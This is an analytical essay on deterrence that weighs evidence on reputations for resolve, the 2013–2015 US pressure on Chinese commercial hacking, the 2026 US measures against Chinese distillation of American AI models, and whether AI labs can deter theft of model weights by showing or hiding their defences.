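Daryl Press made the best-known case against the importance of reputation in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He used declassified documents to study the European crises before the Second World War, the confrontations over Berlin in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that leaders judge a threat by whether the state making it has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. In his view, leaders will believe a country that meets both conditions "even if the country has bluffed in the past" (quoted in Marquez 2014, *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*).

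In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He made a similar threat in 1961. If leaders judged threats by past conduct, American leaders should have come to discount his, but Press found no evidence that they predicted Soviet behaviour from this record.

### What the 1930s are evidence of

Most people who believe in reputations for weakness cite Munich. *Good to Know* (2024), Good Authority's explainer for general readers, calls it the classic example of a failure to deter. Hitler's words seem to support their view. According to notes of a speech to his generals in August 1939, he called Germany's enemies little worms and said he had seen them at Munich.

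In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press found that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. By 1939 it is hard to tell whether they were responding to the balance or to the Allies' record of giving way, because Britain and France had by then both given way several times and lost their military advantage. The earlier crises are more useful because the Allies had already let Germany rearm and send troops into the Rhineland by the spring of 1936. If their record had decided the matter, German leaders should have stopped taking their threats seriously well before the balance shifted.

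Munich also changed the military balance. Germany got the Czechs' border fortifications without a fight, and within six months it had their arms factories too. Hitler could have become bolder after Munich simply because he was stronger.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo thought that Press had counted some effects of reputation as effects of interests. A country that gives up a colony without a fight shows how little it cares about colonies. A rival who later says that the country has no interest in some other colony may have inferred this from the earlier retreat without mentioning it. In the game theorists' models, past conduct matters mainly because it changes estimates of the defender's interests. Press accepted that a leader might reason like this, but he mostly looked for leaders who openly cited an earlier crisis to justify a prediction.

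### What a crisis hides

Another objection comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who has written on how selection distorts the study of deterrence. A challenger considers the defender's record before deciding whether to start a crisis. Suppose ten states want something from a defender, and we rank them from 1 to 10 by how much they want it. If the defender has a record of firmness, only states 9 and 10 challenge it. If it has a record of weakness, the seven states from 4 to 10 do. A historian who studies the two crises involving the firm defender will find two very determined governments discussing ships and troops, and may conclude that the defender's record made no difference. But the record deterred the other five states, which left no crises to study.

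Leaders in a crisis also pay most attention to new information, such as mobilisations and messages, and they already know the opponent's history. So the place to look for an effect of reputation is the decision to start a dispute.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 fits this account. According to a study that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote, the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had always negotiated rather than used force since the Suez crisis of 1956. His most recent example was Rhodesia, where he thought Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects. The junta discussed this record before it invaded. A historian who read only documents from the weeks between the invasion and the British fleet's arrival would find no direct sign of that discussion.

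The Argentine inference was wrong, and Britain fought. Historians also mostly agree that the junta wanted a war to distract from trouble at home, so Britain's record was only part of the cause. Still, the episode is close to what the signal argument needs, because a government saw Britain retreat in some places and expected it to retreat in another. But these places were all colonies or former colonies, so the episode doesn't show that a retreat from somewhere like Rhodesia would lead a rival to doubt Britain's willingness to defend West Germany.

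### Counting the challenges

If reputations influence who starts disputes, the effect should show up in large numbers of cases. Earlier statistical work gave mixed results. Paul Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that states which were conciliatory in one crisis fared worse in the next one with the same opponent, but they often found that states which had bullied fared worse too. Fearon thought the way these studies treated pairs of states with no earlier crisis biased them towards finding an effect. Vesna Danilovic found that a state's interests were a better predictor than its reputation of whether it could protect an ally.

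Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, which includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They gave a country a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it fought and won. They left out ambiguous results such as stalemates. Either reputation scored 1 the following year and fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero. They estimated the chance that one state would start a dispute with another in the next year, controlling for relative power, distance, alliances and type of government.

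They attributed each dispute only to the state that started it. Earlier research had found that, among long-standing rivals, states that back down are more likely to start the next dispute themselves, perhaps to repair their image. A simple count of disputes would have mixed those disputes with attacks by others.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against no yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
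| The same, allowing for how many disputes the target had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers other than the one it yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| Yielded over something else, new challenge over territory | Far smaller rise, not statistically significant |
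| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 per cent higher |

The result for yielding held up in many checks, including in a separate data set of international crises and when the two researchers compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences such as an old grudge. The benefit of victory was less robust, disappearing when they no longer controlled for how often a country got into disputes.

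The data contain about a dozen disputes a year worldwide, so in any one year a given state is very unlikely to challenge another, even if the other has just backed down and the risk has doubled. The effect of backing down was also smaller than the effects of many ordinary measures of power and position.

The study can't rule out causes that change from year to year. A government in political trouble may yield this year and attract a challenge next year because of the same trouble, even if nobody learned anything from the first dispute. The territorial result has a similar weakness. A neighbour that got half of a province may come back for the other half because it wanted the whole province from the start.

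Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who studies American threats, objected in *The Credibility Myth Revisited* that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had not measured reputation, because their data record what a state did rather than what others think of it. In a longer reply for War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, she accepted that a country's record probably influences potential adversaries, but rejected the inference that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

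### What people say when researchers ask them

Experiments can measure beliefs more directly than a list of disputes can. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the features of invented cases and use people's answers to estimate how much each feature matters. Ordinary citizens judged a country's resolve largely by its military capabilities, what it had at stake, the signals it sent and its past conduct. They considered past conduct alongside the power and interests that Press emphasised, and did not treat these as rival explanations.

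Survey respondents also rated democracies as less resolved than autocracies. A smaller group of elite decision-makers agreed with the public about this and about how to read costly signals. If real governments share this view, they see the United States as less resolved because it is a democracy, and better security at AI labs would not change that. However, survey respondents have nothing to lose by being wrong and no intelligence service to advise them.

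Danielle Lupton thinks much of the confusion comes from looking at countries rather than leaders. In *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), she argues that new leaders acquire reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states. She used survey experiments to track how a leader's reputation changes over repeated encounters and what happens when another leader takes over. In archival research, she found that Khrushchev judged Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy differently and responded to both their words and their actions. She concludes that statements count most before a leader has a record, that tough talk followed by weak action does particular harm, and that a reputation is hard to change once it has formed.

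After the failed Bay of Pigs landing and his poor performance at the Vienna summit in 1961, Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would exploit his apparent lack of resolve, and the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba seemed to confirm that fear. But one Soviet leader's view of two presidents is limited evidence. In a review of the book, Brian Blankenship doubted that anyone can isolate the effect of past statements from the context that gave them meaning, and Kathleen Powers, another reviewer, pointed out that enemies tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 14-12*).

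Lupton's account is also hard to reconcile with the dispute data, in which a country's record of yielding predicted new challenges about equally well whether or not the leader who yielded was still in office. Leaders' and states' reputations could both matter. Lupton herself thinks the state's existing reputation has the most influence on how others see a leader at the start of a term.

### Where the debate stands

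Few people now defend either extreme. Don Casler, who reviewed the field with Jervis and Yarhi-Milo in 2021, wrote in a blog post that the research supports neither the "doomsayers" nor people who think there is "nothing to see here". Most of the argument is now about when observers apply what they learned from one case to another.

Evidence from recent American history is mixed. Harvey and Mitton, in *Fighting for Credibility*, studied American attempts to coerce weaker states from 1991 onwards and concluded that reputation played a role, including in the crisis over Syria's chemical weapons in 2012 and 2013. After the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, many commentators expected American credibility to collapse. Joshua Byun disputed this, using survey data on what allies thought, in an interview with the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American military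 role abroad. But adversaries may well read a retreat differently from allies, so his surveys are weak evidence of how Moscow or Beijing saw the withdrawal.

Research by Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University suggests that a state may look less resolute after fighting to protect its reputation than if it had stayed out. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), he used experiments in the United States and Britain, statistics and historical cases to study wars that leaders justified partly by the need to look strong. Such wars can leave the public and its leaders weary of fighting, and adversaries notice. This backlash is more likely when the aim is to change another country's regime, when the war is costly or lost, or when few direct security interests are involved. Vietnam is his main example.

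Each side's resolve may also depend on what it thinks the other believes. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* (Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul, 2021) reports evidence from a survey experiment that people with relevant expertise or experience take such beliefs about beliefs into account. If one side starts to think its opponent is more resolved, its own resolve may weaken, which in turn strengthens the opponent's. By the same logic, a government that becomes convinced its rivals think it is weak may take risks to prove them wrong, whatever they actually think.

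### From military disputes to stolen files

Nearly all of this research concerns open confrontations between armed states. Scholars usually define resolve as the willingness to risk war, and the dispute data include no espionage. A government could sensibly be ready to fight for an ally but not over a stolen file, so its response to theft may be a poor guide to its response to an invasion.

Reputations do seem to form outside military crises. In a separate article for War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo noted that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges, and that researchers have found that reputation matters in government borrowing and economic sanctions. There is no obvious reason why espionage would be different.

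But yielding seems to invite further challenges mainly over the same kind of issue. Yielding over territory greatly increased the risk of another challenge over territory, while yielding over other matters hardly did. If theft works the same way, a country that lets rivals rob its AI labs should expect more theft from AI labs, perhaps some more theft from other industries, and little change in what its rivals do about Taiwan. The opportunity argument already predicts the further theft. The signal argument adds a prediction of bolder acts elsewhere, and the evidence for that is the weakest.

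Under Press's theory, weak security can have wider effects even if it signals nothing about resolve. If a stolen model adds to a rival's military power, for example by helping it find flaws in American networks, the rival may act more boldly because the balance of power has shifted, as Hitler's Germany could after it got the Czech fortifications. A secure lab would prevent this even if its government looked irresolute. So even someone who thinks reputation is a myth has reason to worry about the effects of a theft.

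### Whose resolve does a lab's security reveal?

When a government yields in a military dispute, its resolve is in question, but an AI lab with weak security is a company. The company can earn its own reputation, and keeping quiet about break-ins gives hackers a reason to come back. That reputation affects the odds of another theft, but it isn't evidence of what the president would do in a crisis.

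A rival would have to reason through several steps to get from a company's weak security to the president's lack of resolve. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that Washington knew how poor the security was, and 80 per cent sure that Washington could have ordered something better. Suppose it also sees an even chance that Washington held back because of the cost, rather than from confusion or a belief in leaving companies alone, and an even chance that a reluctance to burden companies carries over to a reluctance to fight. These multiply to 16 per cent. The hypothetical challenger from earlier needed an r of 24 per cent, so it would not act. A rival that was already close to acting would need a lower r.

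Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home can influence the leader's reputation abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. Declining to regulate AI labs is one such choice, so it might make a leader look irresolute to rival states. However, regulation would delay products and annoy companies. These burdens are very different from the losses of a war, so a government's reluctance to regulate is weak evidence about its tolerance for those losses.

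Mercer's psychological theory instead predicts that a spy service will welcome a lab's weak security and attribute it to circumstances such as commercial hurry, but will dislike strong security and attribute it to its opponent's character. Hardening could therefore improve a country's reputation for firmness even though neglect had never damaged it. However, a rival might see the hardening as a sign of hostility and be more alarmed than impressed.

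An observer might more reasonably learn something about interests. An unguarded lab suggests that Washington does not think AI models are worth much protection, just as leaving Rhodesia suggested to Argentina that Britain did not care about colonies. The observer would then expect a mild reaction to stolen weights, but not to anything else. But the United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China at some expense to its own companies, which suggests that it cares a good deal about who leads in AI. China's leaders might therefore take the weak security as a sign of disorganisation rather than indifference.

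A thief learns much more from how a government responds to a theft it has discovered, because the government then knows what happened and chooses among several possible responses. In the invented example, this removes the two doubts at 80 per cent and raises the product from 16 to 25 per cent, just enough to make the challenge worthwhile. The example isn't evidence about any real rival, but much of the uncertainty in it came from not knowing whether Washington had made a decision at all. If Lupton is right, the response would matter most in a president's first months, when foreign governments have little other evidence to judge by.

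It may be hard to tell who decided the response to a theft, though. A federal judge, not the White House, decided that Linwei Ding should serve less than a year for stealing Google's secrets, so a foreign analyst who understands American courts would learn little about the president's resolve from the sentence. If both governments keep a theft quiet, other states learn nothing. Bystanders to the military disputes had more information, and yielding still affected them less than it affected the state that had won the concession.

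## Do threats of punishment reduce state theft?

Governments can also try to deter theft by punishing it. The best-documented attempt is the American campaign against Chinese commercial hacking from 2013 to 2015, which ended with Xi Jinping promising not to support such hacking. Detected break-ins fell by about 90 per cent in two years, but the decline began more than a year before the promise, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

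### From APT1 to the Obama–Xi agreement

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant reported that a hacking group it called APT1 had been stealing from companies for years, and traced the group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015) places the unit in a bureau of the army's General Staff Department, so Mandiant was accusing the Chinese state, not just hackers living in China. Beijing called the accusation irresponsible. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the findings "essentially correct".

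Barack Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi at a summit that June. But Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, had just leaked documents about American spying, and the leaks took up much of the public's attention. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, this complicated any leverage Washington had.

The US government then moved from accusations to penalties. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. In August it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of military aircraft designs, and he later pleaded guilty. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking. By September newspapers were reporting that the government was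 preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, and Obama told business leaders he meant to show Beijing that this was more than "being mildly upset".

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. The agreement did not cover other kinds of spying. When it was reached, the United States had threatened sanctions but not imposed them.

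### What the count of break-ins shows

FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries. More than 70 were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

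The decline began in the middle of 2014, which fits the May indictments better than the agreement. According to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*, the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, when officials were discussing sanctions and Xi was preparing to visit. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, gave some of the credit to the embarrassment caused by the APT1 report and the indictments. FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged the summer drop to avoid bad publicity during the visit. If so, Beijing responded to pressure, though perhaps only until the visit ended.

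Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Some of them seem to have viewed files without stealing them. One group went back to an American software company it had entered in 2014 and opened files on the same navigation project, but this time copied nothing out of the network. Another group collected navigation software at an American technology company until March 2016, apparently to copy it out of the network. In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers still thought China seemed to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

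The count may exaggerate the fall. The national security blog emptywheel pointed out that victims often call in investigators months or years after a break-in, so the figures for recent months could rise later. Suppose hackers were inside 60 networks every month, and investigators learn of a tenth of intrusions within a month and eight tenths within two years. A report written in June 2016 would show 48 intrusions for April 2014 and six for May 2016, a fall of nearly 90 per cent, even though the true number was the same in both months. FireEye could also see only the intrusions that its own customers and products revealed.

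### Other reasons for the fall

FireEye attributed the decline to changes inside China as well as American pressure. Xi was reorganising the army and centralising control of its scattered hacking units. He was also running an anti-corruption campaign against officials who used state resources for their own ends. If some army hackers were stealing company secrets on the side, that campaign would have reduced commercial theft even without American pressure.

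American punishment should have reduced break-ins at American organisations more than elsewhere, whereas a Chinese reorganisation should have reduced them everywhere. FireEye reported a fall across the United States and 25 other countries, which fits the reorganisation better, but it did not publish separate trends for American and foreign organisations. The evidence from individual groups is mixed. One stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, which could reflect worry about American penalties. Another kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools.

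Some groups may simply have become harder to detect. Public exposure embarrasses a group, but it also shows the group which habits gave it away. After a 2014 report exposed one group's favourite tool, the group developed replacements, some designed to evade detection.

Later American accusations fit this explanation. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the terms of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said this broke the 2015 commitment. Prosecutors dated the campaign, which targeted firms that manage other companies' computer systems, to about 2014, so it would have been running throughout the decline FireEye recorded, although officials often describe the theft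 as having resumed. A more careful civilian service may have taken over commercial spying from army units that took little trouble to hide.

By 2018 the two countries were also in a trade war, and a state that has made a promise to avoid sanctions has less reason to keep it once it faces tariffs anyway.

The case is therefore modest evidence that threats of punishment reduce state theft. The indictments and the threat of sanctions probably contributed to a real fall in visible theft by some groups that lasted perhaps two or three years. But it's poor evidence that threats can stop a state from stealing something it badly wants, since the targets were mostly ordinary commercial secrets that Beijing could give up for a while without losing much.

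### Why spying is hard to punish

A government has to know whom to punish. FireEye wrote that it never finds a "smoking gun". Its analysts build a case from the tools a group uses, the hours it works, the language settings left in its software and the kind of data it wants. A clever attacker can fake some of this evidence. Even with a good case, analysts may identify a group without knowing who gave it orders. FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups to the same degree, since they probably included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

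Punishing state theft takes time. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms run by a Chinese contractor whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. The contractor's group had been operating since May 2018, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). If a stolen AI model loses half its value every six months, it has lost about 94 per cent after two years, so a penalty imposed then can't undo much of the thief's gain.

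States also treat much spying as normal, partly because they all do it. After Snowden's leaks, a Chinese state newspaper accused the United States of "hypocrisy and arrogance". The 2015 agreement dealt with this by separating theft for commercial advantage from theft for national security, but FireEye found the line hard to draw because navigation technology, for example, is useful to both an airline and an air force. A frontier AI model is even harder to classify, and the more Washington describes these models as strategic assets, the easier it becomes for Beijing to regard stealing one as ordinary espionage.

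Frequent spying can also dull the victim's reaction. Taiwan's security bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, visited Taiwan in July 2026 and heard the 2024 figure in nearly every meeting, but nobody sounded alarmed.

Indictments are easy to bring but rarely lead to a trial when the defendants live in China. Stronger penalties risk retaliation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favour of sanctions, concedes that China could restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has before, and that the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. Sanctions on Chinese AI companies would also hurt American firms that have built products on those companies' free models.

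### Harder to trace with AI agents

Lee argued in September 2026 that AI is making cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. His main example is an attack on Taiwan's government that July, which the Israeli security firm Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not tell which model the attackers had used.

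Hackers who use an American company's model leave records on its servers, and the company may report them. Chinese companies don't publish such reports, Lee wrote, and only the hacker sees what an open model does on the hacker's own computers. AI agents could also leave fewer of the clues that FireEye relied on, since they can work at any hour and write new tools instead of reusing old ones.

But investigators still have the target, the network addresses and the stolen data as evidence. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, linked a series of attacks to Chinese state-affiliated groups even though the groups had handed much of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. The groups had more than doubled the volume of their attacks. That volume may be a larger problem for punishment than identifying the attackers, because a government that needs months to build one case will fall behind if attacks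 double.

### The 2026 measures against distillation

In 2026 Washington tried a similar approach to the mass copying of American models through distillation. Identifying the culprits was easier this time because the labs could study the accounts used. But each company still sees only part of a campaign. CNAS notes that distillers can spread their requests across several cloud services, and that Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs with the model's developer.

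On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4. It committed the administration to share intelligence with the labs, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, but it imposed no penalties. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese companies, and it sent a formal message to Beijing. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommended adding specific accountability mechanisms to the memorandum.

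H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would publish a list of them. The Commerce Department would then have to decide whether to put each on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could choose whether to freeze their property. Just Security defends this discretion on the grounds that a president who can postpone a penalty can use it in negotiations.

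The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) agreed that existing law was probably inadequate, but called for changes to protect legitimate research. The bill was most likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill. The House has passed its version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), but a Senate motion to begin debate failed in July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (Mondaq, *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*). At the start of December, members of Congress were still pressing for tougher chip controls in the year-end bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that have not become law lapse when the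 new Congress meets in January 2027.

The administration could have used the Entity List without waiting for Congress. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the White House publicly accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in mid-November, still quoted this as a threat.

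### Has anyone stopped distilling?

Distillation does not seem to have declined. Anthropic disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories between its February accusations and September, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, though the disruptions may partly reflect better detection. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to the Reuters investigation. Reuters also found one sign that the pressure was having some effect, which was that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their answers begins.

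Beijing's public position also makes another promise like the one in 2015 less likely. China denied stealing commercial secrets, so it could promise not to steal them without admitting anything. But it openly defends distillation, so agreeing to stop would look like backing down. In September its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

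Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is the closest case to a test of actual punishment. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. In September 2026 American agencies named it among the companies distilling American models. The test is imperfect because the listing did not punish distillation, but it does show that a company already on the list has little to lose from a threat to list it.

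Better defences seem to have had more effect than threats of punishment. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This account comes from one anonymous source, and a company that is late may prefer to blame American obstruction. Even so, it counts against Just Security's claim that private defences cannot change what Chinese labs do.

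The most damaging measure was a Commerce Department rule that is not a punishment for distillation. Since 19 November it has restricted Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Some operators need a permit by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If Moonshot lost all such access, it could go from a major release every six months to one a year or fewer. But the rule applies to companies based in China whether or not they distil, so stopping would not exempt them. It may make distillation more attractive, because the American model does part of the computing.

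### Can punishment replace better locks?

Suppose a spy service would make twenty attempts a year to steal a lab's weights, and threats of punishment cut that number by 90 per cent, the same drop as in FireEye's count.

| Chance that at least one attempt succeeds | 20 attempts | 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Poor lock (50% chance per attempt) | Almost 100% | 75% |
| Good lock (2% chance per attempt) | 33% | 4% |

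Even on this generous assumption about threats, a poorly defended lab would probably still lose its weights. Stopping nine tenths of the theft greatly helps a company that is steadily losing commercial secrets, but a rival may need to steal a model's weights only once. Threats help a lab much more if it is already hard to rob. The figures again treat each attempt as independent.

Punishment also depends on some of the same tools as denial, such as logs of who copies a lab's files. But threats can cover methods that technical barriers do little to stop, such as bribing an employee or distilling a model through fake accounts, because they target the thief whatever the method.

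The threat also has to be believable. Suppose a Chinese company expects distillation to save it $200 million and an Entity List designation to cost it $1 billion. If the company is 90 per cent sure that the Americans will identify it, the threat deters it only if the company thinks the chance that Washington will act is above about 22 per cent. The shelved designations gave such a company a reason to put that chance lower.

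That decision is also better evidence about American resolve than any lab's poor security is. Officials knew about DeepSeek's alleged conduct, a panel had approved a penalty, and the administration chose not to impose it. That choice is closer to the concession in Jervis's model than a badly guarded server is. If weak security at the labs invites bolder acts, a theft that Washington is known to have discovered and left unpunished should invite them more.

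But a rival could also see the delay as bargaining, because the administration was trying to preserve a trade truce. Obama held back sanctions in 2015 and got a promise in return. Holding back probably looks like weakness only if the other side gives nothing in return, and Beijing had offered nothing concrete on distillation. Still, anyone in Beijing who concluded in June that Washington would not impose serious burdens on Chinese AI companies was wrong by November, when the computing rule took effect.

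## Can defences that must stay hidden deter a state?

Hidden defences can deter a state if it learns that they work without learning how. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that denial has an advantage over punishment because good defences keep out even an attacker whom nobody can identify. But defences deter a state only if it believes they work, and a lab that describes them in detail may help the state get past them.

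Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. It has told nobody, so the machine does nothing to stop a rogue American general from attacking. When the Soviet ambassador finally reveals it, another American general dismisses it as a trick. Real governments with secret military capabilities have three options, all with drawbacks:

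1. They can keep the capability secret, but then the adversary does not know there is anything to fear.
2. They can announce it without proof, but then the adversary may think they are bluffing.
3. They can demonstrate it, which convinces the adversary but also helps it find a countermeasure.

In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them harder to hear. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away. The Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the advantage they had lost.

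An AI lab faces a similar choice. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever someone copies more than ten gigabytes from the store that holds a model's weights. If the lab says nothing, spies may think nobody is watching. If it says that it monitors the store closely, they will have little reason to believe it, because every other lab says the same. If it publishes the rule, they can avoid the alarm by copying nine gigabytes at a time.

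### What is a claim worth?

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) explains why a state cannot convince opponents that it is strong just by saying so. If opponents believed such claims, weak states would make them too. To be convincing, a strong state has to do something that a weak one would find too expensive or risky to copy.

Suppose a rival believes that 70 per cent of labs are weak and 30 per cent are strong, but cannot tell them apart. An attempt to steal a model worth $1 billion succeeds 40 per cent of the time against a weak lab and 5 per cent of the time against a strong one. Each attempt costs $200 million, including the expected penalty, so the rival breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of success. It estimates its chance at 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 5, or 29.5 per cent, so it attempts the theft.

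If a lab merely announces that its security is excellent, the rival doesn't change its estimate, because a weak lab would say the same, so the rival still attacks. If the lab produces evidence that only a strong lab could produce, the rival learns that its chance of success is 5 per cent. It would lose $150 million on average by attacking, so it leaves the lab alone.

Most real evidence is less conclusive. Suppose 30 of 100 labs are strong, and an auditor passes 90 per cent of the strong labs and 20 per cent of the weak ones. Then 27 strong labs and 14 weak ones pass, so about a third of certified labs are weak. The certificate is just good enough to deter this rival. If the auditor passed 40 per cent of weak labs, about half of certified labs would be weak and the certificate would not deter it.

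| What the rival sees | Chance that the lab is weak | Chance of success | Expected gain ($ million) | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 29.5% | 95 | Yes |
| A claim any lab can make | 70% | 29.5% | 95 | Yes |
| A certificate from a lax auditor | 51% | 23% | 28 | Yes |
| A certificate from a stricter auditor | 34% | 17% | −30 | No |
| Evidence only a strong lab could produce | 0% | 5% | −150 | No |

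Even perfect evidence that a lab is strong would deter only a rival whose break-even chance of success is between 5 and 29.5 per cent. A rival with a lower break-even point would attack anyway, and one with a higher break-even point would not have attacked even without the evidence. A rival that valued the model at $100 billion would still attack if convinced that its chance was only 5 per cent.

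Proof from some labs also makes the others look weaker. If half the strong labs in the example prove their strength, 82 per cent of the remaining labs are weak, and the rival's chance of stealing from them rises to about 34 per cent. Thieves will then concentrate on these labs, including the strong ones that preferred to keep their defences secret.

### Which defences can a lab show?

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should assume the enemy would get hold of its code system. The system therefore had to stay secure as long as the key, which the army could easily change, stayed secret. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, and the encryption that protects web traffic uses published methods.

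A lab can safely reveal any defence that would still work against a thief who knew how it worked. Most defences have some parts that meet this condition and others that the lab needs to keep secret.

| Defence | What the lab can show | What it should hide |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | The method | The keys |
| Limiting how fast data can leave | The limit, and the hardware that enforces it | Any alarm settings |
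| Requiring two people to approve access | The rule | Who those people are |
| Watching for unusual behaviour | That somebody is watching | What sets off an alarm |
| Planting decoy files | That decoys exist | Which files they are |
| Repairing weak points | Those already repaired | Those still open |

Knowing how fast data can leave a building does not let a spy take out a huge file any faster. But a spy who knows what sets off the alarm can avoid triggering it, and one who knows which employees approve access can try to bribe them.

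Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, propose a similar test for military secrets. They argue that in a long peacetime rivalry a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace that capability, and if the adversary may be unable to respond. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration revealed that it could listen to Soviet air defence radio, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways of listening, and changing the radio procedures would have been expensive for the Soviets. According to East German sources, the United States also had a programme in the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, which it kept secret, apparently because the Soviets could easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

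A limit on outgoing data does well on this test because a thief can do little about it, while an alarm rule does badly because a thief can easily get round it. The main evidence for Green and Long's theory is one long case study of Cold War submarine hunting, so the theory may not apply neatly to companies.

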